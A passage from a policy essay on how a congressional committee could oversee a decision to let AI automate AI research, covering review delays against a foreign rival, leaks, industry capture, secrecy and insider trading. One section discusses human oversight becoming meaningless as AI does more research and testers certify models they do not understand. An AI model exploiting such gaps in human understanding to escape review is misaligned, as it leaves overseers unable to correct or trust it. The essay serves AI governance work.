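If the project's lead over its rival were two months, a three-day wait would use up about 5 percent of it. That seems worth accepting for an outside opinion on a step that may be irreversible. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up the whole lead, so it suits companies under a common rule better than a government facing a foreign rival. If research were already moving ten times as fast, even three days would be a long delay, equal to a month at today's pace, but a mistake made in those three days would also go further.

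Somebody should also test claims about the rival's progress. A committee could question analysts about an estimate that a competitor is three weeks away, much as Feingold questioned CIA officials about Iraq. Hurrying is also dangerous. Chan and colleagues point out that a rival who expects to fall decisively behind might threaten or take preemptive action. The law could let a president shorten the wait for stated reasons, but it should never let him eliminate it.

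A leak from the committee would reveal a decision without handing over the model, because the committee needs the plan and the test results but not the weights or the training methods. Malik and colleagues similarly leave the underlying classified evidence out of their notice. Many engineers on a large project would already know the secret, so 20 members of Congress would add little to the risk of a leak. Still, the news that the United States was about to automate its AI research could by itself alarm a rival, and foreign spies would certainly be interested in the committee's staff.

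### A committee that always agrees

The committee is more likely to fail by approving everything. Members might defer to the president even more than Hamilton expected on war, because they would find the technology hard to follow. Political scientists have also argued that legislators prefer to wait for someone else to raise an alarm, because looking for problems takes effort and wins few votes. Malik and colleagues hope a dated notice would help, since members would only have to respond to it rather than search for problems indefinitely, but they don't claim to know whether it would.

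The AI industry could also capture the committee. Equal numbers from each party would not prevent this, since companies can lobby both. Staff who came from AI companies and hoped to return would have reason to go easy on them. Congress could bar staff from working for those companies for a few years afterward, though that would make hiring harder still. It could also let the minority leaders choose some of the staff, and give project employees a way to bring concerns straight to the committee. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an internal channel in which a representative speaks for an anonymous employee. Extending this channel to Congress would help most when the project's managers were the problem.

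The committee might become a rubber stamp even if everyone was honest. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, human oversight declines as AI does more of the research, and becomes meaningless once people's understanding falls below some level. The testers could truthfully tell the committee that a model had passed without understanding how the model or the test worked. The staff should therefore ask who at the project can explain the latest changes without a model's help. If nobody can, the committee has a reason to refuse approval, whatever the test results.

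### Secrets held by 20 people

Ron Paul's complaint about a "select group" applies more strongly to AGI decisions than to war, because the internal use of a model could stay secret for years. Twenty members might know of a grave danger and be unable to tell their colleagues or voters.

Malik and colleagues propose that the oversight body publish a redacted summary of its findings. An AGI law could go further and require an unclassified notice to every member of Congress within, say, 30 days of the decision, unless the president explained in writing why it should stay secret longer. The notice would come too late to affect the original decision, but in time for the vote on renewal. Without it, the other 515 members would vote on renewing a permission they knew almost nothing about.

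Committee members and their staff could make a lot of money from the same knowledge, because they would learn before investors that a publicly traded AI company's best model had failed its tests, or that the government was about to take over its computers. Federal law already forbids members of Congress from trading on such information, but violations are difficult to prove. Barring anyone with access from owning shares in AI companies would be simpler.
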